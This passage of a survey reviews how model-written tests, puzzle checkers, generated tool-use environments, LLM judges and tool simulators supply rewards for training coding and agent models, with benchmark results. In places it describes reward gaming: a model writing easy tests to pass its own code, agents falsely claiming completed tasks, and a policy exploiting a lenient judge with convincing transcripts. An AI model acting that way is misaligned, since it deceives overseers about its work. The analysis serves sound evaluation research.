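If μ is positive, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. With m tests, the chance of failing to rank the two programs correctly is at most about e^(−μ²m/8).

The condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Wang and colleagues measured a at 36.5% and b at 9.1%. With those rates, μ is still about 0.13 when only 30% of the tests are correct. A mostly wrong set of tests can therefore rank programs, as long as the system counts passes and the errors are independent. The guarantee doesn't cover a checker that requires every test to pass, or the running-sum bug, where the same mistake affects test after test.

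Training improved the tests far more than the solutions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of correct tests on Codeforces problems rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, while the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 7.3% to 12.1%. The model had learned to write correct tests for problems it usually couldn't solve. Picking whichever of 16 solutions passed the most generated tests gave a correct program 25.9% of the time, up from 12.5% before training. After training, nearly one in five of the model's tests was still wrong, as were more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's.

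CURE doesn't need reference solutions, but it needs trusted tests for its 4,500 training problems. Once trained, the test writer can work without them. A 4-billion-parameter version supplied all the rewards for training another model, which improved about as much as it did when the rewards came from trusted tests.

CURE's test writer never sees the program it is testing. If it did, a single model playing both roles could write easy tests to help its own solutions pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with opposing rewards. The code writer gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test writer gets a higher reward when they fail. The test writer can therefore safely read the code and look for weak points. Half of the test writer's reward depends on its tests being valid, which discourages tests that no program could pass.

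One task was to find all distinct sets of three numbers that add up to zero. A program passed the dataset's existing tests but mishandled repeated numbers. The trained test writer found the bug with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. Seeing the code seemed to matter. When the test writer didn't have access to it, a 1.5-billion-parameter code writer scored 68.7% on the benchmark HumanEval+ instead of 72.7%.

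The overall gains were small. At 7 billion parameters, the code writer averaged 70.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 70.4% after training on fixed tests. The paper describes the fixed tests as human-annotated, but humans may not have written any of them. The training problems come from KodCode, a dataset in which language models wrote the questions, solutions and tests.

Even after training, only about 37% of the tests from Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter test writer were correct. Code-A1 runs each test's input through a reference solution and replaces any wrong output, so the test writer only has to supply challenging inputs. UTRL, another system that trains a test writer against a code writer, reportedly produced better tests. According to *RM-RF* (2026), UTRL's 3-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests.

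### Puzzles that are easier to check than to solve

For some problems, a checker doesn't need the answer in advance. Solving a Sudoku takes a long chain of deductions, but a short program can check a finished grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the given digits haven't changed. Writing that program requires knowing only the rules, so a model can write a checker for puzzles it can't solve.

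*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to many kinds of puzzle. Its pipeline prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a keyword, such as "graph coloring", to write three pieces of Python code. The first generates random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, the second turns each puzzle into a written question, and the third checks answers. Each set of code can produce any number of puzzles.

One generated environment fills a grid with random numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down:

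| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The path with the lowest total runs down the left side and along the bottom, adding up to 24. Checking this is harder than checking a Sudoku, because adding up the path confirms its total but doesn't show that every other path has a higher one. The checker therefore solves the puzzle itself, computing the lowest total cell by cell. The environment depends on this being easy for a program, though it is laborious for a model reasoning in words.

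In ReSyn, a model writes puzzle environments and their checkers from about 100 keywords. The model reviews the code for each environment and sends failures back for revision. It then attempts puzzles at five difficulty levels, and the pipeline keeps an environment only if the success rate falls as the difficulty rises. This removes trivial or impossible puzzles and checkers that always return the same verdict, but it wouldn't catch a checker that misapplies one rule at every level. Eight attempts per keyword yielded 418 environments, from which the team drew 16,000 training puzzles.

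He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the puzzles with three different sources of reward. They tested it on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and on BBEH, a harder successor:

| Source of the reward | BBH | Relative gain on BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.9% | – | 11.2% |
| Model-written checker | 75.2% | 14% | 14.6% |
| Answer computed by model-written code | 74.9% | 14% | 14.2% |
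| Answer the model reasoned out in words | 68.8% | 4% | 14.3% |

On BBH, nearly all of the difference was between using code and not using it. A checker beat a code-computed answer by only 0.3 points, within the margin of error. On BBEH, the three methods scored almost the same. The paper nevertheless presents its results as evidence that writing checkers works better than writing solutions.

The BBH gain may also come partly from the team drawing many of its keywords from BBH's own task types. But scores rose on other benchmarks too, including from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, which tests school-level maths. Using a wider variety of environments also helped. With the total number of puzzles held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25.

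ReSyn's puzzles have definite right answers. *FrontierSmith* (2026) extends generated checking to open-ended coding problems, where a program gets a score rather than a pass or fail. One agent writes the test inputs and another writes the scoring program. If the scores of several sample solutions are too close together or contradict the solutions' known relative quality, the second agent revises the scoring program. This catches a scoring program that can't tell solutions apart, but one that ranks the samples correctly could still reward the wrong thing in a new solution.

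### How often the tests are wrong

One way to measure false acceptance is to add tests and count how many previously passing programs fail. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a small benchmark of Python functions, which reduced models' success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%.

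Extra tests can also be wrong. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that the extended tests rejected. Researchers inspected such disagreements and found that only about half of the programs were wrong. Counting every disagreement as a false acceptance would therefore roughly double the original tests' estimated error rate.

Model-written tests seem more likely to reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi base this on Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests to block wrong patches and Rajan ran each new test on the developer's fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the fix and so were defective. The causes included a wrong import path and a test that demanded the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

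The 61.9% figure covers first drafts from one older model on 11 tasks, including retries after earlier failures. This error is also easier to remove, because running a test on the reference solution exposes it immediately. Tests that pass this check can still let wrong patches through. A judge approved some of them as blocking a particular wrong patch, and Rajan could check 42 of those verdicts by running the code. In 16 cases, the wrong patch still passed. In an earlier run without the reference check, the judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one repair.

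More recent results are mixed. Rajan cites *SWEPatchTest*, an October 2026 benchmark in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. Rajan's own updated pipeline, which runs every test on both the reference solution and the wrong patch, found a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data. The first figure is the success rate of whole suites, while the second counts a wrong fix as covered if any test passes both checks. Rajan's approach also requires a reference solution and a known wrong patch, which a newly invented problem doesn't have.

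## Agent World Model: a thousand generated tool-use environments

A newly invented task for an agent lacks both a reference solution and an environment to run in. If the task is to add a song to a playlist, someone first has to build a music app with songs and playlists in it. Agent World Model, a pipeline from the cloud data company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, uses GPT-5 to write the app, its data, the tasks and the checking code. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pipeline produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools (functions an agent can call) and 10,000 tasks.

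According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek had already built a similar pipeline, which creates thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model, and an Alibaba team had built one to produce examples for fine-tuning. Neither company released its pipeline or environments. Snowflake made its work public, and other groups have since retested the models it trained.

### A music app, stage by stage

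The pipeline starts with the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 expands the list to 1,000 scenarios, some real (Gmail, Spotify) and some invented (record-keeping software for vets). A filter keeps applications whose users mainly create, read, update and delete records. It rejects news sites and search engines, because a model can't convincingly fake their content. Spotify is a borderline case because GPT-5 can make up playlists and listening histories but not the music.

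GPT-5 then writes ten tasks per scenario before any of the software exists, and the later stages use these tasks as requirements. Each task assumes that the user has already logged in, and must include all the necessary details and be possible through function calls rather than clicks. One Spotify task is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes".

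GPT-5 then writes the database schema, which defines the tables and their columns. The playlist task needs tables of songs, artists and playlists, plus one that records which songs are in which playlist. GPT-5 is supposed to add only tables that the ten tasks need, and Spotify ended up with about 25.

No task can be done in an empty database, so GPT-5 identifies the data each task requires and adds sample records. In this example, those are the song, its artist and the "Driving Vibes" playlist. GPT-5 also adds records that don't match, so that searches have to filter them out. The environments are small, averaging 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven per table.

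GPT-5 first specifies each tool's name, inputs and outputs, and then writes the code. In early trials without a specification, it often produced inconsistent interfaces. The Spotify environment has 45 tools for actions such as searching for an artist or creating a playlist, and about 2,400 lines of code. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

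Finally, GPT-5 writes a checking function for each task. The function for the "Blinding Lights" task opens the versions of the database from before and after the rollout. It looks up the playlist and the song, lists the playlist's contents in both versions and reports whether the song was added. GPT-5 also describes what success and failure should look like.

This function has at least two weaknesses. It uses only the first song that matches the title and artist, so if the database held both a single and an album version, an agent that saved the version listed second would appear to have failed. It also ignores everything outside the playlist, so it would not report that an agent had deleted a different playlist. τ-bench would catch that deletion because it compares the whole database.

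### The repair loop and its limits

The pipeline tests each generated component by running it. If something breaks, a model summarizes the error and adds the summary to the original prompt, and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. The pipeline allows up to 10% of a database's tables or data insertions to fail, but the app has to start. Between 87% and 88% of components succeeded, depending on the stage, and they needed about 1.13 attempts on average.

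The loop mostly catches crashes. An app passes if it starts, responds to a health check and lists its tools, so a function that saves songs to the wrong playlist could get through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop doesn't check for logic errors. The pipeline also doesn't solve the tasks, so it has no reference solution for testing the checking code. OpenSWE, by contrast, runs each checker on code with and without a developer's fix.

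Generating 100 samples with this light approach cost $57.09, including $23.74 for tool specifications, $13.75 for sample data, $12.81 for app code and only $2.21 for checking code. An environment therefore costs well under a dollar, even if the $2.21 covers one task per environment instead of all ten. OpenSWE spent about $20 on each of its environments.

### Bugs in most environments

In a sample of 100 environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83%. Many of the bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs. Tasks that a bug makes impossible are a bigger problem for training, because the policy gets no reward whatever it does. GPT-5.1 classed 14.0% of tasks as blocked in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 11.5%.

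Wang and colleagues had the same models review EnvScaler, a rival pipeline from Song and colleagues that also generates environments, tasks and checking functions as code. EnvScaler starts from existing collections of tasks. Its 191 environments are simpler, averaging 19 tools and 662 lines of code, compared with 35 tools and 1,985 lines in Agent World Model. The reviewers found fewer bugs per environment in EnvScaler, but judged that 57.1% and 46.8% of its tasks were blocked. These are language models' estimates, and Wang and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own system, but the gap is wide.

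People who inspected Agent World Model's bugs attributed 44% of them to inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. The prompt probably caused many of these, since it forbids GPT-5 from writing error handling or validating anything beyond an input's type. Another 14% of the bugs came from operations that broke the database's rules.

Blocked tasks also make it harder to judge how difficult the tasks are. During training, an 8-billion-parameter model never solved 23.7% of its tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the reviewers' estimates hold for the training tasks, roughly half of the unsolved ones may have been impossible.

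### Training on 526 environments

Limited computing power restricted training to 526 environments and 3,315 tasks. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO. Each step used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, so it needed 1,024 copies of the environments, each with its own database. Resetting a copy only requires restoring its database to the initial state. Training in these environments was more effective than training in a version where GPT-5 simulated the same tools.

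The team tested the models on τ²-bench and two other outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests function calling, from single calls to longer exchanges, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

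EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's starting tasks may overlap with that benchmark. Agent World Model is also at a disadvantage there because its tasks don't involve talking to a customer.

The 12-point gain on BFCLv3 came mainly from easy tasks. Accuracy rose by 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most. The multi-turn score rose from 43.88 to 45.00, matching EnvScaler's. The score for recognizing when no function was suitable fell from 76.42 to 70.80, probably because of a rule that ended a rollout with a reward of −1 if the policy broke the required calling format. The rule reduced formatting errors but also penalized the policy for declining to use a tool.

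Later tests by rival teams found little or no benefit at this size. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 28.65 across four benchmarks, slightly below the 29.23 of the model it started from, while EnvScaler's model averaged 32.72. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Agent World Model version scored the same as the model it started from on three benchmarks and two points lower on the fourth.

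Part of the explanation may be how each team ran its tests. Wang and colleagues had every model use tools through two general functions, one to list them and one to call them. With this setup, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 59% on BFCLv3's single-turn categories before training. In EnvFactory's tests, the same untrained model scored 84.31% on single-turn tasks and the trained one scored 84.80%. Much of the original gain could therefore have come from learning an unfamiliar interface.

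The retests could also be unfair to Agent World Model. Its models learned to work with only the last few turns of a conversation. When the 4-billion-parameter version got the full history, its τ²-bench score dropped from 22.57 to 9.35, so a different setup could hide real improvements. Both rival teams were also promoting their own systems. The smaller model did improve somewhat in EnvFactory's tests, rising from 33.50 to 40.75 on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks.

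### Code collects the evidence and a judge decides

Agent World Model uses GPT-5 as a judge instead of a programmatic reward. GPT-5 assigns the reward based on the whole rollout and the checking function's report. The reward is 1 if the agent completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it, and 0 if the agent made a mistake or the environment failed.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because generated software misbehaves in ways that can mislead a checker. In one rollout, the agent asked an app to create a routine, but the database looked the same before and after. A code check that required a change would have failed the run. The judge passed it, classifying the transcript as a success that didn't require a change.

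Another case shows why the judge needs the code. A tool error led an agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and add a session to the duplicate. Each step seemed to succeed, so a judge that saw only the transcript could easily have passed the run. The database comparison showed that the intended event was unchanged.

Letting the judge overrule the code is risky, though. An agent that claims to have done a job but hasn't, a common failure in τ²-bench, also leaves the database unchanged. Under its instructions, the judge should treat the code's findings as possibly wrong and not rely on them fully. A policy could learn to exploit that leniency by writing more convincing transcripts.

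To find out how much each part contributes, the team trained models with the judge alone, the code alone and both together:

| Model size | Source of the reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Judge alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Judge with code | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Judge alone | 65.44 | 31.03 | 10.62 |
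| 14B | Code alone | 65.04 | 29.50 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge with code | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

The combination of code and a judge did best in every column. Wang and colleagues also conclude that code alone beats a judge alone, but their results don't support this as a general rule. At 14 billion parameters, the judge alone did better on all three benchmarks, and on MCP-Universe it did better at every size. On τ²-bench, training with either one alone left the 14-billion-parameter model below its untrained score of 36.69.

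This is decent evidence that, in these environments, combining a judge with code works better than using either alone. But the code-only reward was pass or fail, while the combined reward gave partial credit, so the judge may not account for the whole difference between those two. The team also reports only one result per setting, and some gaps are tiny, such as the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.55-point advantage on MCP-Universe, which amounts to about one task.

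The experiment doesn't show what was wrong with the code-only reward either. Nobody compared the code's verdicts with correct ones, so the code might mostly have rejected good rollouts, accepted bad ones, or done both. The pipeline never tested its checking functions on a reference solution, so better-tested code might rely less on a judge.

The team measured consistency by having three models each judge 100 rollouts five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of the rollouts, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for the open model Qwen3.5. High consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because a judge that passed every rollout would also be perfectly consistent. The test also left out GPT-5, the judge that set the rewards in training.

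The judge added about $1.80 per training step, or about $173 over a full 96-step run, so cost was not a reason to avoid it.

### Making a task harder without changing its answer

Other teams have tried to keep the check in code, mostly by doing more to establish the right answer before training. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents COVERT, which starts with an easy task and then complicates everything except the answer.

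Suppose a user asks for Tesla's share price and the agent has a single tool that looks up prices. The correct call and its result are known. COVERT can refer to the company indirectly, add similar tools that don't help, change the format of the output or put the price in a long log. None of this changes the correct call or the final answer, so a program can still compare the agent's response with the original.

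An exact check doesn't work for every complication COVERT adds. If the tool returns a connection error, the agent should report the failure instead of inventing a price. If the user leaves out a necessary detail, the agent should ask for it. These responses can take many forms, so COVERT uses a judge for these two kinds of complication and an exact check for the other four.

Training with COVERT raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 56.5 to 59.9 on BFCLv3 and from 53.0 to 59.3 on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. Its score on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks fell from 15.6 to 14.9, perhaps because COVERT's tasks don't require the agent to manage a lasting state. The exact check is also only as reliable as the original answer, which a model wrote and a judge approved.

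*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves with tools. In one task, the agent has to find the number closest to a target in a hidden sorted list, using a tool that reveals one position at a time. For each task, running the original problem's existing solution gives the correct answer. CodeGym has more than 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments, but the tasks resemble puzzles more than everyday work. The solutions come from KodCode, so language models wrote many of them.

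### Comparing the agent's route as well as its result

EnvFactory builds fewer environments than Agent World Model and tests them more thoroughly. One agent looks up documentation for real services, a second writes the database and tools, and a third tests whether each tool returns the right result and changes the database correctly. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools.

To create a task, EnvFactory first picks a sequence of tools that fit together, such as a hotel search that returns the ID needed for a booking. A model then writes a request that requires those tools, and rewrites it to sound more like one from a real user by leaving out details the agent can infer. Agents attempt the request several times, and the pipeline keeps the best attempt as the reference solution.

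The reward has three parts:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj measures how closely the policy's tool calls match the reference, and R_state measures whether the final database matches. P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weight α sets the balance between the first two, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

The reward checks the calls as well as the database because many requests only look something up and leave the database unchanged. It can't rely on the calls alone, since different sequences can do the same job. When the team varied α, weighting the two equally gave the best score on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, 41.38%, and dropping either one lowered the score. A policy that uses a valid sequence that differs from the reference still loses part of its reward, which is a milder form of false rejection.

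Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average across four benchmarks from 29.23 to 30.82, and the rest of the training raised it to 33.40. EnvFactory still requires judgment to choose the best reference attempt, but only once per task instead of once per rollout.

### Testing the check before training

CrossEnv addresses two gaps in Agent World Model, which lacks tasks that involve several applications and has checks that nobody has tested. A typical CrossEnv task is to book a restaurant that suits the arrival time in a flight app and the hotel's location in a booking app. Separately generated apps may contain conflicting data, such as different addresses for the same hotel, so the pipeline first makes their data consistent.

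The pipeline then carries out a planned sequence of actions, which becomes the reference solution, and writes checking rules based on the task's goal and the results of those actions. The rules must accept the reference solution when the pipeline repeats it from the start, and reject deliberately flawed versions, such as one that skips a step or enters a wrong value. An agent then attempts the task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed.

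Yu and colleagues checked a sample of 100 tasks, and every reference solution passed. In tests on parts of the sample, skipping a required action always prevented full credit, while looking things up in a different order didn't affect the score. These tests check for both false acceptance and false rejection, but only for the mistakes and variations the team thought of.

After some initial fine-tuning, the policy trained with GRPO on rewards from the rules. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on Claw-Eval, a test of general assistant work, rose from 14.4 to 23.6, but its score on τ²-bench rose only from 11.5 to 12.3. In a separate comparison, the team further trained two copies of a fine-tuned model, one on tasks within single apps and the other on tasks spanning several. The second copy did better on all three benchmarks in that comparison, including 20.0 against 15.4 on Claw-Eval.

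*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also breaks each task into separate requirements and checks them with code. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. If the starting database already satisfies a requested change, the pipeline rewrites the task so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. The team built and audited 191 application domains this way and linked most of them into 246 larger environments. It also collected tasks from existing human-written software.

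Davinci-Tool scores much higher than the other systems without using reinforcement learning during live rollouts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first imitated 30,395 successful attempts by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which raised its τ²-bench score from 52.4 to 85.1. The team then returned to selected points in the model's own attempts, restored the database and tried alternative actions. The checks identified which alternatives led to success, and training on 1,150 pairs of actions compared this way added 3.1 points. As with OpenSWE, most of the improvement came from imitating attempts that had passed.

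## Tools and users played by language models

Agent World Model and similar systems generate software for an agent to use, and much of the effort goes into making that software work. A simulator avoids this work by having a language model read the policy's tool call and write what the tool might have returned, without running any code. In customer-service tasks, another simulator usually plays the customer, even when the shop's database is real. Developers can replace a simulated tool they distrust with a program, but replacing a simulated customer is much harder.

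### A model that invents every reply

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) introduces Simia, in which one model plays all the tools and scores the agent's attempt at the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the expected format of the replies, the conversation so far and one example of a completed task, and writes a reply to each call the agent makes. In one case, an agent asks an airline's system for the details of customer nina_cho_7712. The simulator has no customer records, so it makes up an address, a date of birth and a credit card that fit the reservation already in the conversation.

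When the policy finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini judges the whole attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Simia has no database, so the reward cannot come from a state-based check.

When a language model plays the tools, nobody has to build the software. Adding a new domain means describing its tools, but it also requires some examples. For τ²-bench, Li and colleagues started with about 5,000 conversations from the same airline and retail domains. For OfficeBench, which tests office work across several applications, they started with 76 tasks that o4-mini had completed using a single application.

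Most of the improvement came from imitation. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote tens of thousands of complete conversations, including the user's messages and the tools' replies, and the policies learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning with simulated tools came afterwards:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench (airline and retail) | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
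| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-bench (airline and retail) | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning in the real OfficeBench environment. It solved 60.8% of tasks involving two applications and 28.6% of those involving three, compared with 64.7% and 34.5% for the model trained with the simulator. They suggest that the simulator's feedback was more helpful. The real environment returns short, fixed error messages, while the simulator gave specific reasons, such as a meeting clashing with a lunch break. This is a single comparison with one small model, but it suggests that a simulator can be useful for training without behaving exactly like the software it replaces.

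### When the same call gets different replies

A language model simulating a database may return different records for the same lookup, whereas a real database returns the same record unless something has changed it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* why this inconsistency disturbs reinforcement learning, which compares many attempts at the same task.

Suppose the policy tries to cancel an order in eight rollouts and starts each one with the same lookup. The simulator replies that the order is pending in four rollouts and that it has already shipped in the other four. The policy cancels the pending orders, earning a reward of 1 each time, and fails on the rest. Under GRPO, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the lookup in half the rollouts and away from it in the other half, only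 because the simulator answered the same lookup inconsistently.

SynthAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, addresses this by keeping a list of earlier calls and replies for each task. The simulator looks for an equivalent call in the list and reuses its reply. If it finds none, it generates a new reply, which is added to the list. Lyu and colleagues first considered retrieving only similar past calls, but the list was short enough to show the simulator in full. Sixteen rollouts with ten calls each produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was about 30.

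According to Lyu and colleagues, the list makes training much more stable, but they don't report a comparison without it. One weakness is that the list identifies a call only by its tool and arguments, not by the state of the environment. If an agent looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again, both lookups count as the same call, but the second should return a different status. A simulator that copied the stored reply would report that the order was still pending.

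SynthAgent's tasks may rarely have this problem. In one task, the agent creates a family newsletter for an elderly person, using tools that transcribe a voice message, find a quotation, describe a photo and format the result. The voice message doesn't exist, so the simulator invents a transcript about planting marigolds. These tools produce text and don't change a shared record. This may be why a 30-billion-parameter simulator worked as well as a 235-billion-parameter one when Lyu and colleagues compared them on 5,000 tasks.

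As in Simia, a judge sets the reward. It uses a list of requirements for each task and gives credit for the share of steps the agent completed and the share of necessary questions it asked the user. The reward drops to zero if the agent does something forbidden, such as transcribing a recording without confirming that it lasts at most 90 seconds.

The system generated 15,096 tasks, each with its own small set of tools. A simulated user holds back important details until the agent asks for them. To find out how much this contributed, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without the hidden details. All the trained versions also practised on maths and search problems:

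| Training | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | τ²-bench retail | BFCL-V4 multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Maths and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks, all details given | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks, some details hidden | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Training with simulated tools alone helped little. Most of the gain came when the policy also had to question a simulated user, which is the skill τ²-bench tests.

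### The same tasks with and without working software

Agent World Model provides a more direct test of simulated tools. Wang and colleagues trained one set of models in its executable environments and another with GPT-5 simulating the environments, using the same tasks and tools. The table also includes their runs in which a judge scored executable environments without help from code:

| Model size | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
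|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Simulated tools | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| 8B | Executable tools, judge alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Executable tools, judge with code | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | None | 61.25 | 36.69 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Simulated tools | 67.68 | 31.39 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Executable tools, judge alone | 65.44 | 31.03 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Executable tools, judge with code | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

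The full version of Agent World Model beat the simulator on every benchmark at both model sizes. On BFCLv3, the gap was 13.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the consistent state that a database provides.

The difference in reward offers another explanation. A simulated app has no real database for checking code to inspect, so its reward probably rested on weaker evidence than Agent World Model's. When Wang and colleagues took the checking code away from the judge in the executable environments, most of the advantage over simulation disappeared, and at 14 billion parameters the two sets of scores were nearly the same. Much of the benefit of executable tools may come from giving the checking code a real database to inspect, and less from giving the agent more accurate replies. This is only a reasonable guess,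 because there is just one reported result per setting.

The BFCLv3 gap is also weak evidence about long tasks, because for the 8-billion-parameter model it came mainly from single-turn questions. On one group of these, the model scored 80.44 after executable training and 56.35 after simulated training. On multi-turn tasks, the scores were much closer, at 45.00 and 41.88. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on multi-turn tasks after simulated training (52.38) than after executable training (51.88).

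The two approaches differ more clearly in cost. Agent World Model's environments are cheap to generate and then run as ordinary code. A simulator avoids the initial cost but needs a model call for every action. With GPT-5 as the simulator, 1,024 rollouts per training step at 8.5 actions each (Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on these tasks) would take about 8,700 calls per step and about 840,000 over a 96-step run. A small simulator on a team's own hardware, like SynthAgent's, is much cheaper.

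### How accurately models predict what software will do

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) directly measured how accurately models simulate tools. They ran an agent in EnvScaler's executable environments, recorded what every tool call did, and selected 400 calls from 167 environments. For each call, a model receives the tool's source code and the environment's complete state before the call, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. A program accepts the prediction only if it exactly matches what happened when the code ran.

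The table gives the percentage of calls for which each model predicted the resulting state correctly. The middle columns group the calls by how many changes they should have made. The group with no changes contains lookups and calls that fail:

| Model | No changes (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All 400 calls | All, with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
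| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 32.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17.0 | 24 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12.0 | 16 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16.0 | 22 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14.0 | 28 | 41.0 | 41.3 |

All seven models were nearly perfect when no changes were needed. Their accuracy fell to 50% or less when one or two changes were needed and to 17.5% or less when three to six were needed.

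Liu and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off, although the task involves tracing code. Even with reasoning on, no model reached 25% on the 300 calls that changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. Developers have since released stronger models than these seven, and those may do better.

A call's difficulty depends on more than the number of changes it makes. Blocking ten consecutive days in a property's calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern, and six models predicted them perfectly. Calls that made exactly five changes were among the hardest, with accuracy between 0% and 4%. A larger follow-up with 100 calls at each level confirmed that accuracy drops overall as the number of changes rises. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two and 1% to 6% for five.

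Some of these failures are unfair because software often records the current time or creates an ID from it, and nobody can predict such a value from the code. In one call that verifies a login code, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. A simulator that made up a plausible time would not harm training.

Unpredictable values don't explain most of the drop. For six of the models, Liu and colleagues found that 23% to 28% of failures on calls with three or more changes involved such a value. Even if those answers counted as correct, the models would get only about 30% to 42% of these calls right.

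Other errors were plain mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. Four models refused to record three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the four rejected ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The tool's code contained no rule to justify this.

A wrong state can be hard to notice because the reply often looks right. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 predicted the exact reply 90% of the time but the correct state only 2%. In a rollout, the agent would read that its action had succeeded and carry on. A later lookup might contradict that reply, and a state-based check on the simulated data could fail an agent that had done everything correctly.

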